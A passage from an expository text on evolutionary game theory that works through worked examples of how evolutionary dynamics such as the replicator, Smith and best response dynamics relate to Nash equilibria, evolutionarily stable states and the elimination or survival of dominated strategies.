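The bonus for rare strategies represents something that the payoffs leave out. Logit choice results when each agent adds a random amount, drawn from a particular bell-like distribution, to the payoff of each strategy and then picks the highest total. The random amounts could equally be errors or differences in taste, and Sandholm notes that dynamics of this kind also describe populations of exact optimisers who want different things. If the amounts are differences in taste, the 27% who cooperate are choosing what they prefer, because they like cooperating by more than the 1 unit of payoff they give up.

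## Equilibrium and stability results that rest on the assumption

Six standard results connect equilibrium with how populations evolve. Each proof uses the link between payoffs and growth at one step, but the results differ considerably in how strong that link must be. Positive correlation is enough for some, while the best-known result, that a population returns to an ESS, requires a stronger link.

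### Rest points and Nash equilibria

Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of any dynamic with positive correlation, because no possible movement from an equilibrium makes Σᵢ VᵢFᵢ positive. The same is true under monotone growth if unused strategies never appear. All strategies in use at an equilibrium earn the same payoff, so they grow at the same rate. That rate must be zero, because growth rates weighted by population shares average to zero. Weak payoff positivity allows the population to move away from a Nash equilibrium, because it restricts the dynamic only when some strategy earns more than the average, which never happens at an equilibrium.

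Under imitation, a rest point need not be a Nash equilibrium. A population made up entirely of hawks, for example, doesn't change even though it isn't at equilibrium. But such rest points are unstable. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, state this precisely for the replicator equation as part of what they call the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. A rest point is a Nash equilibrium if it is Lyapunov stable, or if some path that starts with every strategy in use converges to it.

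To see why, suppose that z is a rest point but not a Nash equilibrium. Some strategy would then earn more than the average at z. By weak payoff positivity, at least one such strategy, j, has a positive growth rate per head, Gⱼ. Nobody can be playing j at z, or its share would be rising and z would not be at rest. Growth rates change continuously with the state, so Gⱼ stays above some positive number g throughout a small region around z. If anyone in a population in that region plays j, the share playing j grows at least as fast as e^(gt), which eventually carries the population out of the region. So z is not stable, and no path with every strategy in use can converge to it.

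The proof uses the assumption to give j a positive growth rate. Weak payoff positivity is enough for that step, and either monotone growth or payoff positivity implies it. Positive correlation is not enough, because a population that never moves satisfies it, and all of its states are stable, even those that are not equilibria. Adding Nash stationarity makes the result immediate, since a path can converge only to a rest point and every rest point is then an equilibrium.

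The theorem doesn't specify how long the escape takes, and Sandholm notes that it is always slow close to such a rest point. Under the replicator equation, a hawk-dove population takes about 5 units of time to go from one dove in a thousand to one in ten, and about 12 to get there from one in a million.

A Nash equilibrium need not be stable. Suppose two people each earn 1 if both play the first strategy, 2 if both play the second, and nothing otherwise. With two-thirds of the population on the first strategy, both strategies earn 2/3, so this is an equilibrium. But if a few more people adopt either strategy, that strategy earns more than the other and keeps growing.

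### Strict equilibria

Under monotone growth, every strict equilibrium is stable. Let eₖ be a strict equilibrium in which everyone plays strategy k. The growth rate of k is zero at eₖ because its share is already one. Every other strategy earns less than k there, so its growth rate is negative. By continuity, these rates stay negative near eₖ, so the other strategies die out exponentially.

Sandholm showed that strong positive correlation near the equilibrium is enough, even though it lets strategy k lose ground for a while. His proof follows the payoff deficit

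L(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ(Fₖ(eₖ) − Fᵢ(eₖ)),

which is the average amount people give up by not playing k, valued at the payoffs that hold when everyone plays k. It is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change is

dL/dt = −Σᵢ VᵢFᵢ(eₖ).

Positive correlation uses almost the same sum, with current payoffs Fᵢ(x) in place of the equilibrium payoffs Fᵢ(eₖ). Strong positive correlation keeps the correlation between movement and current payoffs at or above some fixed c > 0. Close enough to the equilibrium, replacing current payoffs with equilibrium payoffs changes the correlation by less than c/2. The correlation therefore stays above c/2, and L falls whenever the population moves. Under ordinary positive correlation, the correlation could shrink to zero as the population approached the equilibrium, and replacing the payoffs could then reverse its sign.

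For example, suppose the strategies earn 2, 1.9 and 0 when everyone plays strategy 1, so that L = 0.1x₂ + 2x₃, and strategy 2 is drawing people equally from strategies 1 and 3, so the shares change in the proportion −1, +2 and −1. The equilibrium strategy is losing people, but the correlation is 0.46 and L is falling, because each person who leaves strategy 3 gains 1.9 while each person who leaves strategy 1 loses only 0.1. This can't last, because once almost nobody plays strategy 3, L can fall further only if people move from strategy 2 to strategy 1.

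This argument makes eₖ Lyapunov stable. It is asymptotically stable if there are no other rest points nearby where the population could stop. Sandholm also proved that monotone imitative dynamics and pairwise comparison dynamics satisfy strong positive correlation near every strict equilibrium, as does the Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamic. The same proof works for several interacting populations if each satisfies strong positive correlation separately. The condition can fail when people judge strategies from small samples, and strict equilibria can then lose their stability.

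### An ESS under the replicator equation

At a mixed ESS the strategies in use earn the same, so no single strategy keeps a payoff advantage throughout the surrounding region. The standard proof of stability instead uses a measure of how far the population is from the ESS. Write x* for the ESS and x for the current state, and define the relative entropy

H(x) = Σᵢ x*ᵢ ln(x*ᵢ/xᵢ),

adding over the strategies in use at x*. Because ln a is at most a − 1, H is never negative, and it is zero only when x = x*. Along a path of the replicator equation,

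dH/dt = −Σᵢ x*ᵢ (dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ

= −Σᵢ x*ᵢ (Fᵢ(x) − F̄(x))

= −(Σᵢ x*ᵢFᵢ(x) − Σᵢ xᵢFᵢ(x)).

The bracket in the last line is the average payoff of a small group with the ESS proportions minus the average payoff of the population. The definition of an ESS makes this difference positive at every nearby state other than x*. So H falls steadily, and the population converges to x*.

In the hawk-dove game with 60 per cent hawks, a group split evenly between hawks and doves has an average payoff of 0.30, while the population's average is 0.28. H is then about 0.0204 and is falling at a rate of 0.02.

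The proof uses the assumption in the second line, when it substitutes Fᵢ − F̄ for the growth rate per head. For other imitative dynamics, that line becomes dH/dt = −Σᵢ x*ᵢGᵢ(x), which is minus the growth rate of the mixture x*. The population's own mixture x always has a growth rate of zero. The proof therefore needs the mixture with the higher average payoff to have the higher growth rate, a condition called aggregate monotonicity. Apart from changes of speed, only the replicator equation satisfies this condition. Under ordinary monotone growth, one mixture can earn more than another and still grow more slowly, so H can rise.

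Most other imitative dynamics nevertheless return to an ESS, for a different reason. In one family of these dynamics, strategy i grows at rate f(Fᵢ) − f̄, where f is smooth. Near a mixed equilibrium, all the strategies in use earn nearly the same payoff m. Over such a small range of payoffs f is almost linear, so f(Fᵢ) − f̄ is approximately f′(m)(Fᵢ − F̄), which is the replicator growth rate multiplied by f′(m). Cressman proved a general version in 1997. As Sandholm reports it, the linear approximations to all imitative dynamics at a given rest point are positive multiples of one another, except in borderline cases where the linear approximation doesn't determine stability.

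This makes every regular ESS stable under typical imitative dynamics. An ESS is regular if it meets two further conditions. First, every unused strategy must earn strictly less than those in use. Second, loosely, when a small share of people shift among the strategies in use, the strategies they join must lose payoff relative to the ones they leave. Formally, if zᵢ is the change in strategy i's share, Σᵢ zᵢ × (the resulting change in Fᵢ) must be negative to first order for any such shift z. In hawk-dove, moving a share d of the population from dove to hawk lowers the hawk payoff by 3d and the dove payoff by d, so the sum is −3d² + d² = −2d².

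### Positive correlation does not make an ESS stable

Outside the imitative family, positive correlation says less about the direction of movement than an ESS needs. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, studied this problem in games where, for any two states x and y,

Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)(Fᵢ(y) − Fᵢ(x)) ≤ 0.

They called these stable games, and Sandholm later called them contractive. Whenever people switch strategies in such a game, the strategies they leave gain at least as much payoff as the ones they join. Examples include symmetric zero-sum games and road networks where delays rise with traffic. If people meet in random pairs and an ESS uses every strategy, the game is strictly stable, meaning the inequality is strict whenever x and y differ. The ESS is then the only Nash equilibrium, and its defining inequality holds at every other state, not only nearby ones.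 The entropy argument therefore shows that the replicator equation converges to the ESS from any state where every strategy is in use.

Hofbauer and Sandholm built a dynamic that satisfies positive correlation and Nash stationarity but fails to converge in a stable game. The game is standard rock-paper-scissors. As in the Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamic, agents switch to strategies that earn more than the average, but they nearly ignore a strategy if the one it beats is also doing well. The rate of switching to rock is

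[F̂_R]₊ × g(F̂_S),

where F̂_R and F̂_S are the excess payoffs of rock and scissors. The factor g is 1 when scissors earn no more than average. It falls steadily to ε² as their excess payoff rises to ε, and stays there. The rates for paper and scissors follow the same pattern around the cycle.

In a population with 20 per cent rock, 30 per cent paper and 50 per cent scissors, rock earns 0.2, scissors earn 0.1 and paper earns −0.3, and the average is zero. Under the Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamic, agents switch to rock at rate 0.2 and to scissors at rate 0.1, which brings the population closer to equal shares. Under the modified rule with ε = 0.05, the rate for rock drops to 0.0005 and the rate for scissors stays at 0.1. Scissors, already above a third of the population, grow further, and the population moves away from equal shares. Positive correlation still holds, mainly because agents are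 leaving paper. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that, for ε below 0.1, many starting states lead to a permanent cycle.

Equal shares are not an ESS in standard rock-paper-scissors, but they become a regular ESS if a win earns 2 and a loss −1, and a similar construction still makes the population leave them. With three strategies, the possible states form a triangle, so directions of movement are angles in a plane. Near equal shares, the payoffs point about 11 degrees inward from the tangent to a circle around the equilibrium. Under the replicator equation, the population moves in that direction and spirals in. Suppose instead that agents' choices always turn the movement 30 degrees outward from the payoffs. The correlation between movement and payoffs is then 0.87 at every state near the equilibrium, so even strong positive correlation holds there. But the population moves about 19 degrees outward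 and spirals away from the ESS.

Strong positive correlation is enough for stability at a strict equilibrium because payoffs point in nearly the same direction everywhere nearby. Around a mixed ESS, that direction turns through a full circle, so a small, consistent bias can build up as the population moves around the equilibrium.

Hofbauer and Sandholm ruled out such a bias with a condition called integrability. It requires the switching rates to be the partial derivatives of a single function of the excess payoffs. The simplest way to satisfy it is for the rate of switching to each strategy to depend only on that strategy's own excess payoff, as in the Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamic. There the function is Γ = ½ Σᵢ ([F̂ᵢ]₊)², and its rate of change is

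dΓ/dt = Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢ(∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ)Vⱼ − (Σⱼ [F̂ⱼ]₊)(Σᵢ VᵢFᵢ).

In a stable game, the first term is never positive, and positive correlation makes the second term negative whenever the population moves. Γ therefore falls until the population reaches the set of Nash equilibria. The modified rule has no such function, because its rate for rock depends on the payoff to scissors.

Different dynamics need different functions, and each one in the table falls over time in a strictly stable game.

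| Dynamic | Quantity that falls |
|---|---|
| Replicator | Relative entropy H |
| Best response | Highest payoff minus average payoff |
| Brown-von Neumann-Nash | ½ Σᵢ ([F̂ᵢ]₊)² |
| Smith | ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ([Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊)² |

For pairwise comparison dynamics in particular, the rate of switching from strategy i to strategy j must depend only on j and the payoff gap between the two. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that otherwise players can leave a good strategy faster than a bad one. In 2015, Sandholm still described convergence from every starting point in these games as an open question for imitative dynamics other than the replicator equation.

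The same functions establish local stability in games that are not stable as a whole. Near a regular ESS with every strategy in use, payoffs behave as they do in a stable game, so the same proofs apply. For a regular ESS that leaves some strategies unused, Sandholm added a penalty to the functions for the share of people playing those strategies. Unused strategies earn strictly less, so the population moves back towards the ones in use. A regular ESS is therefore stable under the best response dynamic, and under excess payoff and pairwise comparison dynamics that meet the extra conditions.

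### Stable states that are not ESSs

Taylor and Jonker's example showed that the replicator equation can return a population to a state that is not an ESS. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain that a state is an ESS exactly when relative entropy falls along every nearby path of the replicator equation. Asymptotic stability requires only that the population eventually converge to the state, and the population can move further away before it does.

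Zeeman proved in 1980 that in rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, the mixed equilibrium attracts every path with all three strategies in use exactly when the product of the three winners' gains exceeds the product of the three losers' losses. Suppose that when paper meets rock, paper gains 1 and rock loses 2, while in each of the other two pairings the winner gains 3 and the loser loses 1. At equilibrium, half the population plays rock and a quarter plays each of the other strategies. This equilibrium is stable because the gains multiply to 9 and the losses to 2.

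The equilibrium is not an ESS, however. With 60 per cent rock, 15 per cent paper and 25 per cent scissors, the population's average payoff is 0.285, while a small group with the equilibrium proportions would average 0.275. At that state, relative entropy rises at the rate 0.01. Near the equilibrium the population spirals, and over each full turn relative entropy falls more than it rises.

### Potential games

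In some games, positive correlation alone rules out cycles. A game is a potential game if a single function f of the population state has the payoffs as its partial derivatives, so that Fᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ. By the chain rule,

df/dt = Σᵢ FᵢVᵢ.

Positive correlation means exactly that the potential function f increases whenever the population moves, so the population can never return to a state it has left. Sandholm shows that every state the path keeps coming close to must be a rest point. With Nash stationarity, all of those states are also equilibria. A state is then asymptotically stable exactly when it is a local maximum of f with no other equilibrium arbitrarily close to it.

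A game has a potential if an extra player of strategy j affects the payoff to strategy i exactly as much as an extra player of i affects the payoff to j. Commuting is an example, because two routes affect each other only through the roads they share. Another example is any game in which two people who meet always get the same payoff. In games of this second kind, the potential f is half the population's average payoff, and any dynamic with positive correlation raises that average.

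In general f does not measure welfare. Suppose one road always takes an hour, and another takes a number of hours equal to the share of commuters who use it. The second road is faster until everyone is on it, so any dynamic with positive correlation and Nash stationarity leads to everyone using it, and the average trip takes an hour. Splitting the commuters evenly would cut the average to 45 minutes. Sandholm cites a theorem of Roughgarden and Tardos that when delays increase linearly with traffic, total delay at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible, which is the ratio in this example.

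The potential also separates stable equilibria from unstable ones. If people earn 1, 2 or 3 for matching on the first, second or third strategy and nothing otherwise, the potential is f = ½(x₁² + 2x₂² + 3x₃²). This game has seven Nash equilibria. The three in which everyone plays the same strategy are local maxima of f and are stable. The other four, which are mixed, are not local maxima and are unstable.

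### Two populations playing hawk-dove

With two separate populations, one can always play hawk and the other dove, and this changes which equilibrium is stable. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) analysed a version in which members of each population meet only members of the other. Two hawks get 0 each, and two doves get 9 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 15 and the dove gets 3.

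Let s₁ and s₂ be the hawk shares in the two populations. A member of population 1 earns 6 − 9s₂ more as a hawk than as a dove, and a member of population 2 earns 6 − 9s₁ more. Hawks therefore earn more than doves in each population when fewer than two-thirds of the other population are hawks, and less when more than two-thirds are. If both shares are two-thirds, nobody gains by switching.

In a square with s₁ on the horizontal axis and s₂ on the vertical axis, a vertical and a horizontal line at two-thirds separate four regions.

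- In the lower left, both populations have few hawks, so both shares rise and the path moves up and to the right.
- In the upper right, both shares fall.
- In the upper left, population 1 has few hawks and population 2 has many. Playing dove is better in population 1 and playing hawk is better in population 2, so s₁ falls and s₂ rises. The path cannot leave this rectangle, and it ends at the corner where population 1 is all doves and population 2 all hawks.
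- In the lower right, the same happens with the roles reversed.

Almost every path that starts in the lower left or upper right rectangle crosses into one of the other two and stays there. The exceptions lead to the mixed point. If the dynamic is smooth, then near that point ds₁/dt is approximately a(2/3 − s₂) and ds₂/dt is approximately b(2/3 − s₁), where a and b are positive speeds, so a gap between the two shares tends to widen and the paths that reach the mixed point form a single curve. Under the replicator equation, this curve is the diagonal s₁ = s₂.

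For example, if the hawk shares start at 0.5 in population 1 and 0.6 in population 2, under the replicator equation they initially rise at rates of 0.15 and 0.36. Population 2's share passes two-thirds first, and from then on doves earn more than hawks in population 1. Population 1 ends up all doves, with a payoff of 3, and population 2 ends up all hawks, with a payoff of 15.

The argument uses the assumption only to fix the signs of ds₁/dt and ds₂/dt. Because each population has two strategies, either monotone growth or payoff positivity is enough to determine them, as is positive correlation combined with Nash stationarity. Relative speeds matter only for paths that start in the lower left or upper right, where they determine which population ends up as the hawks.

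A single population corresponds to the diagonal of the square, where s₁ = s₂. The mixed point attracts everything on that line, but a slight difference between two separate populations moves them off it. The theory of stable games does not show that the mixed point is stable for two populations either. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that if payoffs depend only on what other populations do, a stable game always satisfies its defining condition with equality, so it cannot be strictly stable.

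Swapping the strategy names in one population turns hawk-dove into a coordination game. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2023) note in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* that the proof extends to every two-player, two-action coordination game. They had earlier found in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (2021) that people who rely on small samples can settle at an inefficient mixed state instead.

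### Games in which populations never settle

No version of the assumption guarantees that a population reaches equilibrium in every game. If a win in rock-paper-scissors has a payoff of 1 and a loss has a payoff of −2, equal shares of the three strategies are still the only equilibrium, but the population moves away from it under the replicator equation. It passes close to all rock, then all paper, then all scissors, and stays near each for longer every cycle. In Sandholm's examples, the population settles into cycles that keep all three strategies in use under the best response, logit, Brown-von Neumann-Nash and Smith dynamics.

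A better dynamic cannot solve the problem in general. Hofbauer and Sandholm constructed a three-strategy game, called hypnodisk, in which no smooth dynamic with positive correlation and Nash stationarity brings the population to equilibrium unless it starts there. The only equilibrium is at equal shares. Inside a small circle around that point, payoffs are those of a coordination game and push the population outwards. Outside a larger circle they push it inwards, and between the circles their direction changes gradually. Payoffs in both the inner disc and the outer region come from a potential, so positive correlation forces the population to leave both regions. It ends up in the ring between the circles, which contains no equilibrium and hence no rest point. Because the state space of a three-strategy game is two-dimensional, the population's path must then approach a closed loop.

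With several populations, stability can fail whether or not higher-payoff strategies grow. In Mismatching Pennies, each of three players chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability. According to Sandholm, Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that in three-population games of this sort, if each population's switching rule ignores the other populations' payoffs, any rest point whose stability can be determined from the linear approximation is unstable.

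Viossat showed that evolutionary dynamics can eliminate every strategy used in any correlated equilibrium, a broader kind of equilibrium that game theorists had hoped might describe where such populations go. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of strategies at random from a known distribution and privately tells each player which strategy to use, and no player gains by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and there are often many others. Some learning rules, by contrast, do lead to correlated equilibrium on average over time, even when play never settles.

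His example adds a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors. In one version, a win among the first three strategies earns 0.1, a loss earns −1 and a draw earns 0. The fourth strategy earns −0.2 against each of them and 0 against itself, and they each earn −0.1 against it. In the only correlated equilibrium, everyone plays the fourth strategy. This equilibrium is strict, so a population that starts close to it stays close.

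The population can also start near the edge of the triangle formed by rock, paper and scissors. When almost everyone plays rock, rock earns about 0, paper about 0.1 and the fourth strategy about −0.2. Paper takes over, then scissors, and the fourth strategy does badly each time. It does better than the others when rock, paper and scissors are about equally common, because each of them then earns −0.3. But the population spends less and less time away from the three corners, and the fourth strategy dies out.

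The proof depends only on the growth rates at the corners. The fourth strategy must shrink at each one. When almost everyone plays rock, paper must also grow more slowly per head than scissors shrinks, and the same must hold at the other two corners with the roles rotated.

Monotone growth fixes the signs of these rates, and making the reward for a win small enough controls their sizes. Viossat proved that the fourth strategy then dies out from every starting state in some region, under any smooth monotone dynamic that varies continuously with the payoffs, and in all games with payoffs close enough to these. He found the same kind of elimination under the best response and Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamics.

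## Whether dominated strategies die out

No dynamic reaches equilibrium in every game, so game theorists have also asked whether the population at least stops playing strictly dominated strategies. A strictly dominated strategy earns less than some other strategy at every population state. No belief about what others are doing could justify playing it, and game theorists traditionally discard it before any further analysis. The standard example is cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which always earns 1 less than defection.

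The answer depends on the dynamic, and on whether the better alternative is a single strategy or only a mixture.

### When one strategy dominates another

Suppose that strategy i strictly dominates strategy j and that both are in use at the start. Suppose also that growth is monotone and unused strategies never appear. The ratio of the two shares then obeys

d/dt ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = Gᵢ(x) − Gⱼ(x).

Strategy i earns more at every state, so the right-hand side, the gap between the growth rates, is always positive. The growth rates are continuous over the whole set of population states, edges included. Because that set is closed and bounded, the gap has a positive minimum, ε. The ratio xᵢ/xⱼ therefore grows at least as fast as e^(εt), and since xᵢ can't exceed one, xⱼ falls to zero.

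Viossat credits this result to Akin, who proved it for the replicator equation in 1980, and to Nachbar, who extended it to monotone dynamics in 1990. In the prisoner's dilemma under the replicator equation, the growth rate of defectors exceeds that of cooperators by exactly 1, so the ratio of defectors to cooperators grows as e^t. If defectors start as one in a thousand of the population, cooperators fall below one in a thousand within 14 units of time.

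Nothing in the argument depends on where the population is heading. The other strategies can cycle forever and j still dies out.

The argument also applies to strategies that become dominated once others have died out. Let strategy A earn 2, 2 and 1 against A, B and C, let B earn 1, 1 and 3, and let C always earn 0. No strategy dominates B at first, because B earns the most when C is common. But A dominates C, so C dies out. A earns 1 − 3x_C more than B, where x_C is C's share of the population, so once that share is below a third, A earns more than B and B dies out too.

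A strategy that is only weakly dominated can survive. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never earns less and sometimes earns more. Suppose A always earns 1, B earns 0 against C and 1 otherwise, and C always earns 0. A weakly dominates B but gains on it only while C is present, and C is dying out. If the three start with equal shares under the replicator equation, the ratio of A to B never exceeds √3, so B ends up with more than a third of the population. Bernergård and Mohlin, in *Evolutionary Selection against Iteratively Weakly Dominated Strategies*, give conditions under which monotone imitative dynamics eliminate such strategies, and apply them to first-price auctions and to price competition between two firms.

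A nearly extinct strategy can still affect the shares of the others. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2011), in *Strictly Dominated Strategies in the Replicator-Mutator Dynamics*, added rare random mutation to the replicator equation. Suppose strategies 1 and 2 earn 1 against themselves and each other, while strategy 3 earns 0 against both of them and 0.5 against itself. Against strategy 3, strategy 1 earns 11 and strategy 2 earns 1. If mutants are equally likely to adopt each strategy, then by their formula the population settles at 91 per cent strategy 1 as the mutation rate approaches zero. If strategies 1 and 2 did equally well against strategy 3, the population would settle at an even split between them. Strategy 3's share goes to zero in both cases.

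### When only a mixture dominates

Suppose the food a strategy brings in depends on the season. Strategy 1 brings in 9 units in the wet season and 1 in the dry season, strategy 2 does the reverse, and strategy 3 brings in 4.9 in each season. Neither strategy 1 nor strategy 2 dominates strategy 3, but an even mixture of them does, because it averages 5 in each season.

Let each strategy's growth rate per head be √Fᵢ minus the population average of √F. This dynamic is monotone, since more food always means faster growth. If each season lasts one unit of time, the logarithm of strategy 1's share changes by 3 + 1 = 4 over a year, minus an amount common to all strategies. The figure for strategy 3 is 2 × √4.9 = 4.43, so its share grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year relative to each of the others. Starting from equal shares, strategy 3 has 97 per cent of the population after ten years, although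 the even mixture would earn more in every season.

Under the replicator equation, a strategy's growth depends on the food itself, so the yearly totals are 10 for strategies 1 and 2 and 9.8 for strategy 3. Strategy 3 falls to 6 per cent after ten years.

The proof by ratios fails in this example because no single ratio moves steadily in one direction. Strategy 1 gains on strategy 3 in the wet season and loses ground in the dry season. The quantity to follow is

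w = ½ ln x₁ + ½ ln x₂ − ln x₃,

which changes at the rate ½G₁ + ½G₂ − G₃. That is the growth rate of the mixture minus the growth rate of strategy 3. If the difference stays above some positive number, w rises without limit. Its first two terms can never be positive, so ln x₃ must fall without limit, and strategy 3 dies out. Monotone growth puts G₃ somewhere between G₁ and G₂, which leaves the sign of the difference open. In the example it is 2 − 2.21, which is negative.

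Convex monotonicity requires that if a mixture earns more than a pure strategy, it also grows faster. Hofbauer and Weibull proved that this condition eliminates every strictly dominated pure strategy, provided all strategies are in use at the start. They also showed that it is close to necessary. If growth rates depend only on current payoffs and the condition fails, there are games in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from a large set of starting states. Viossat's *Evolutionary dynamics and dominated strategies* (2015) compares the effect to attitudes to risk. A person whose utility is the square root of money prefers a sure 4.9 to an even chance of 1 or 9, although the gamble averages 5.

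The seasons in this example come from outside the population, but Hofbauer and Weibull found a game in which the population itself produces the alternation. In one version, rock, paper and scissors each get 9 units of food for a win, 4.5 for a draw, 1 for a loss and 1 against a fourth strategy. The fourth strategy gets 4.6 against each of them and nothing against itself. An even mixture of rock, paper and scissors dominates the fourth strategy because it averages 4.83 against any of the three and gets 1 against the fourth.

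If growth is the square root of food, many starting states lead to a cycle in which nearly everyone plays rock, then paper, then scissors, for longer each time. During each of these periods, most meetings are draws, and the fourth strategy's payoff of 4.6 is slightly higher than the payoff from a draw. The fourth strategy therefore survives at about 9 per cent of the population. Under the replicator equation, the same population converges to equal shares of rock, paper and scissors, and the fourth strategy dies out.

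Mixtures can also be dominated. A mixture dies out if, from some time on, at least one of its strategies is always close to extinction. Viossat collected the conditions that guarantee elimination in each case. The result for concave monotone dynamics was new, while Samuelson and Zhang had proved the one for aggregate monotone dynamics. The last column gives the shape of f that each condition requires when strategies grow at the rate f(Fᵢ) − f̄.

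| Dominated strategy | Strategy that dominates it | Condition for elimination | Shape of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Pure | Monotone | Increasing |
| Pure | Mixture | Convex monotone | Increasing and convex |
| Mixture | Pure | Concave monotone | Increasing and concave |
| Mixture | Mixture | Aggregate monotone | Rising straight line |

Under the best response dynamic, every strictly dominated pure strategy dies out without further conditions. Such a strategy is never a best reply, even if only a mixed strategy dominates it. Because nobody switches to it and its players leave at rate 1, its share falls as e^(−t).

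### Separate generations

A dominated strategy can survive even under the replicator equation if the population breeds in separate generations. The growth of strategy i then depends on ln(C + Fᵢ), where C is background fitness and Fᵢ is the strategy's payoff. Because this function is concave, a steady payoff produces more growth than a variable one with the same average.

Suppose the seasons alternate from one generation to the next and C is zero. Over two generations, before dividing by the population's own growth, strategies 1 and 2 each multiply by 1 × 9 = 9 and strategy 3 multiplies by 4.9² ≈ 24, so strategy 3 far outgrows them. Background fitness weakens this effect because it makes each generation's change smaller. In this example, (C + 1)(C + 9) exceeds (C + 4.9)² once C is above about 75, and strategy 3 then dies out. Viossat attributes to Cabrales and Sobel the general result that,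 for any given game, dominated strategies die out if C is large enough.

Dekel and Scotchmer discovered the failure in 1992, in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*. Their game adds a fourth strategy, D, to rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 2.35 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. D earns 1.1 against each of the other three and 0 against itself. An even mixture of rock, paper and scissors narrowly dominates D because it averages about 1.117 against any of the three and earns 0.1 against D, as does each of the three on its own.

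When generations don't overlap and there is no background fitness, the population spirals outwards whenever D is rare, until nearly everyone plays one or two of the other strategies. The average payoff is then at most 1.09, while D earns about 1.1, so D's share grows. Some strategy always earns more than D, but so few play it at that point that it barely raises the average. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that if D is present at the start, it dies out only if rock, paper and scissors start with exactly equal shares. In continuous time, the same payoffs make the population spiral inwards, and D dies out.

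The result also depends on what offspring inherit. Dekel and Scotchmer showed that D dies out if individuals can inherit mixtures and every mixture is present at the start, because some individuals then play the mixture that dominates D. In the seasonal example, an animal that mixes evenly between strategies 1 and 2 gets an average of 5 in every generation, so its descendants multiply by 25 over two generations. Those of an animal that plays strategy 3 multiply by 24.01.

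Dekel and Scotchmer also let D compete with "optimizers", who inherit the rule of playing a best reply to the previous generation and so never play a dominated strategy. The optimizers all choose the same strategy in each generation, so they always draw with one another and earn 1, while D earns 1.1 against them. D grows whenever its share of the population is below half, and at half both groups average 0.55. The two groups therefore settle at equal numbers. This example doesn't depend on the length of a generation.

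### A dominated twin that survives

In all these failures, no single strategy dominates the survivor. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, showed that a strategy can survive even when another pure strategy always earns more. Their theorem covers every dynamic that meets four conditions:

- Continuity: small changes in payoffs or in the population state cause only small changes in the motion.
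- Positive correlation.
- Nash stationarity.
- Innovation: if the population is not at a Nash equilibrium and an unused strategy is a best reply, that strategy's share starts to rise.

The Smith and Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamics meet all four of the theorem's conditions. The replicator equation violates Nash stationarity and innovation, and the best response dynamic violates continuity, so the theorem does not contradict the results showing that these two dynamics eliminate dominated strategies.

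The construction starts from a game in which the population cycles. For the Smith and Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamics, rock-paper-scissors with 1 for a win and −2 for a loss is enough. Hofbauer and Sandholm then added a twin of scissors, a fourth strategy with exactly the same payoffs as scissors. Under the Smith dynamic, agents draw candidates from a list in which scissors and the twin each appear once, so people from rock and paper join both at the same rate. Scissors and the twin also lose the same fraction of their players. The difference between their shares therefore obeys

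d(x_S − x_T)/dt = −r(x_S − x_T),

where r is the total rate at which a scissors player switches to other strategies. The difference shrinks whenever scissors players are leaving, and the population approaches a cycle on which the two shares are equal. This cycle goes around the state where rock and paper have a third each and scissors and the twin have a sixth each. So on part of every lap, more than a sixth of the population plays the twin.

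The last step is to lower the twin's payoff by a small amount d at every state, so that scissors strictly dominates it. By continuity, the cycle moves only slightly if d is small enough, so from most starting states the twin's share keeps returning to above one-sixth forever. Hofbauer and Sandholm note that changing the stakes can raise this bound to any number below one-half, because the cycle can go around a state where nearly everyone plays scissors or its twin.

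One moment on such a path shows how the twin recovers when it becomes rare. Let the penalty be 0.1, and suppose 10 per cent of the population plays rock, 60 per cent paper, 29 per cent scissors and 1 per cent the twin. Scissors earns 0.4, the twin 0.3, paper −0.5 and rock −0.9. Under the Smith dynamic the scissors share rises at the rate 0.67 and the twin's at 0.60, because both earn much more than rock or paper. Relative to its current share, though, the twin grows about 26 times as fast as scissors. Twin players move to scissors at a rate of only 0.1 per head. Before many have moved, rock becomes the better choice and people start to leave both scissors and the twin.

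The ratio proof fails here because it requires scissors to grow faster per head than the twin at every state. Under the replicator equation it does, and the difference in growth rates is always 0.1.

The proof of the general theorem can't rely on the difference between the shares shrinking, because the theorem's four conditions allow agents to be biased against the twin. Hofbauer and Sandholm instead used the hypnodisk game, in which every dynamic that meets the conditions cycles, and added an exact twin of one of its three strategies. Suppose the long-run motion included states where nobody plays the twin. It would then have to include a complete loop of such states around the equilibrium. Every such loop passes through states where the original strategy is a best reply. The twin is also a best reply there, so by innovation some people would take it up, which contradicts the assumption.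 The twin's share therefore stays above some positive number, even after a small penalty. Without symmetry between strategies, however, that number could be well below one-sixth.

Dominated strategies can survive if agents depart even slightly from imitation. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of scissors to an exact twin never changes, so even a slight additional influence eventually determines it. Hofbauer and Sandholm simulated a game with payoffs of 1 for a win and −1.1 for a loss, in which agents gave 90 per cent weight to the imitation protocol and 10 per cent to the Smith protocol. The shares of scissors and an exact twin became equal, and the twin survived when given a small payoff penalty. Pure imitation doesn't guarantee elimination either. In *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) found copying rules that similarly favour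 rare strategies.

### How large the penalty can be

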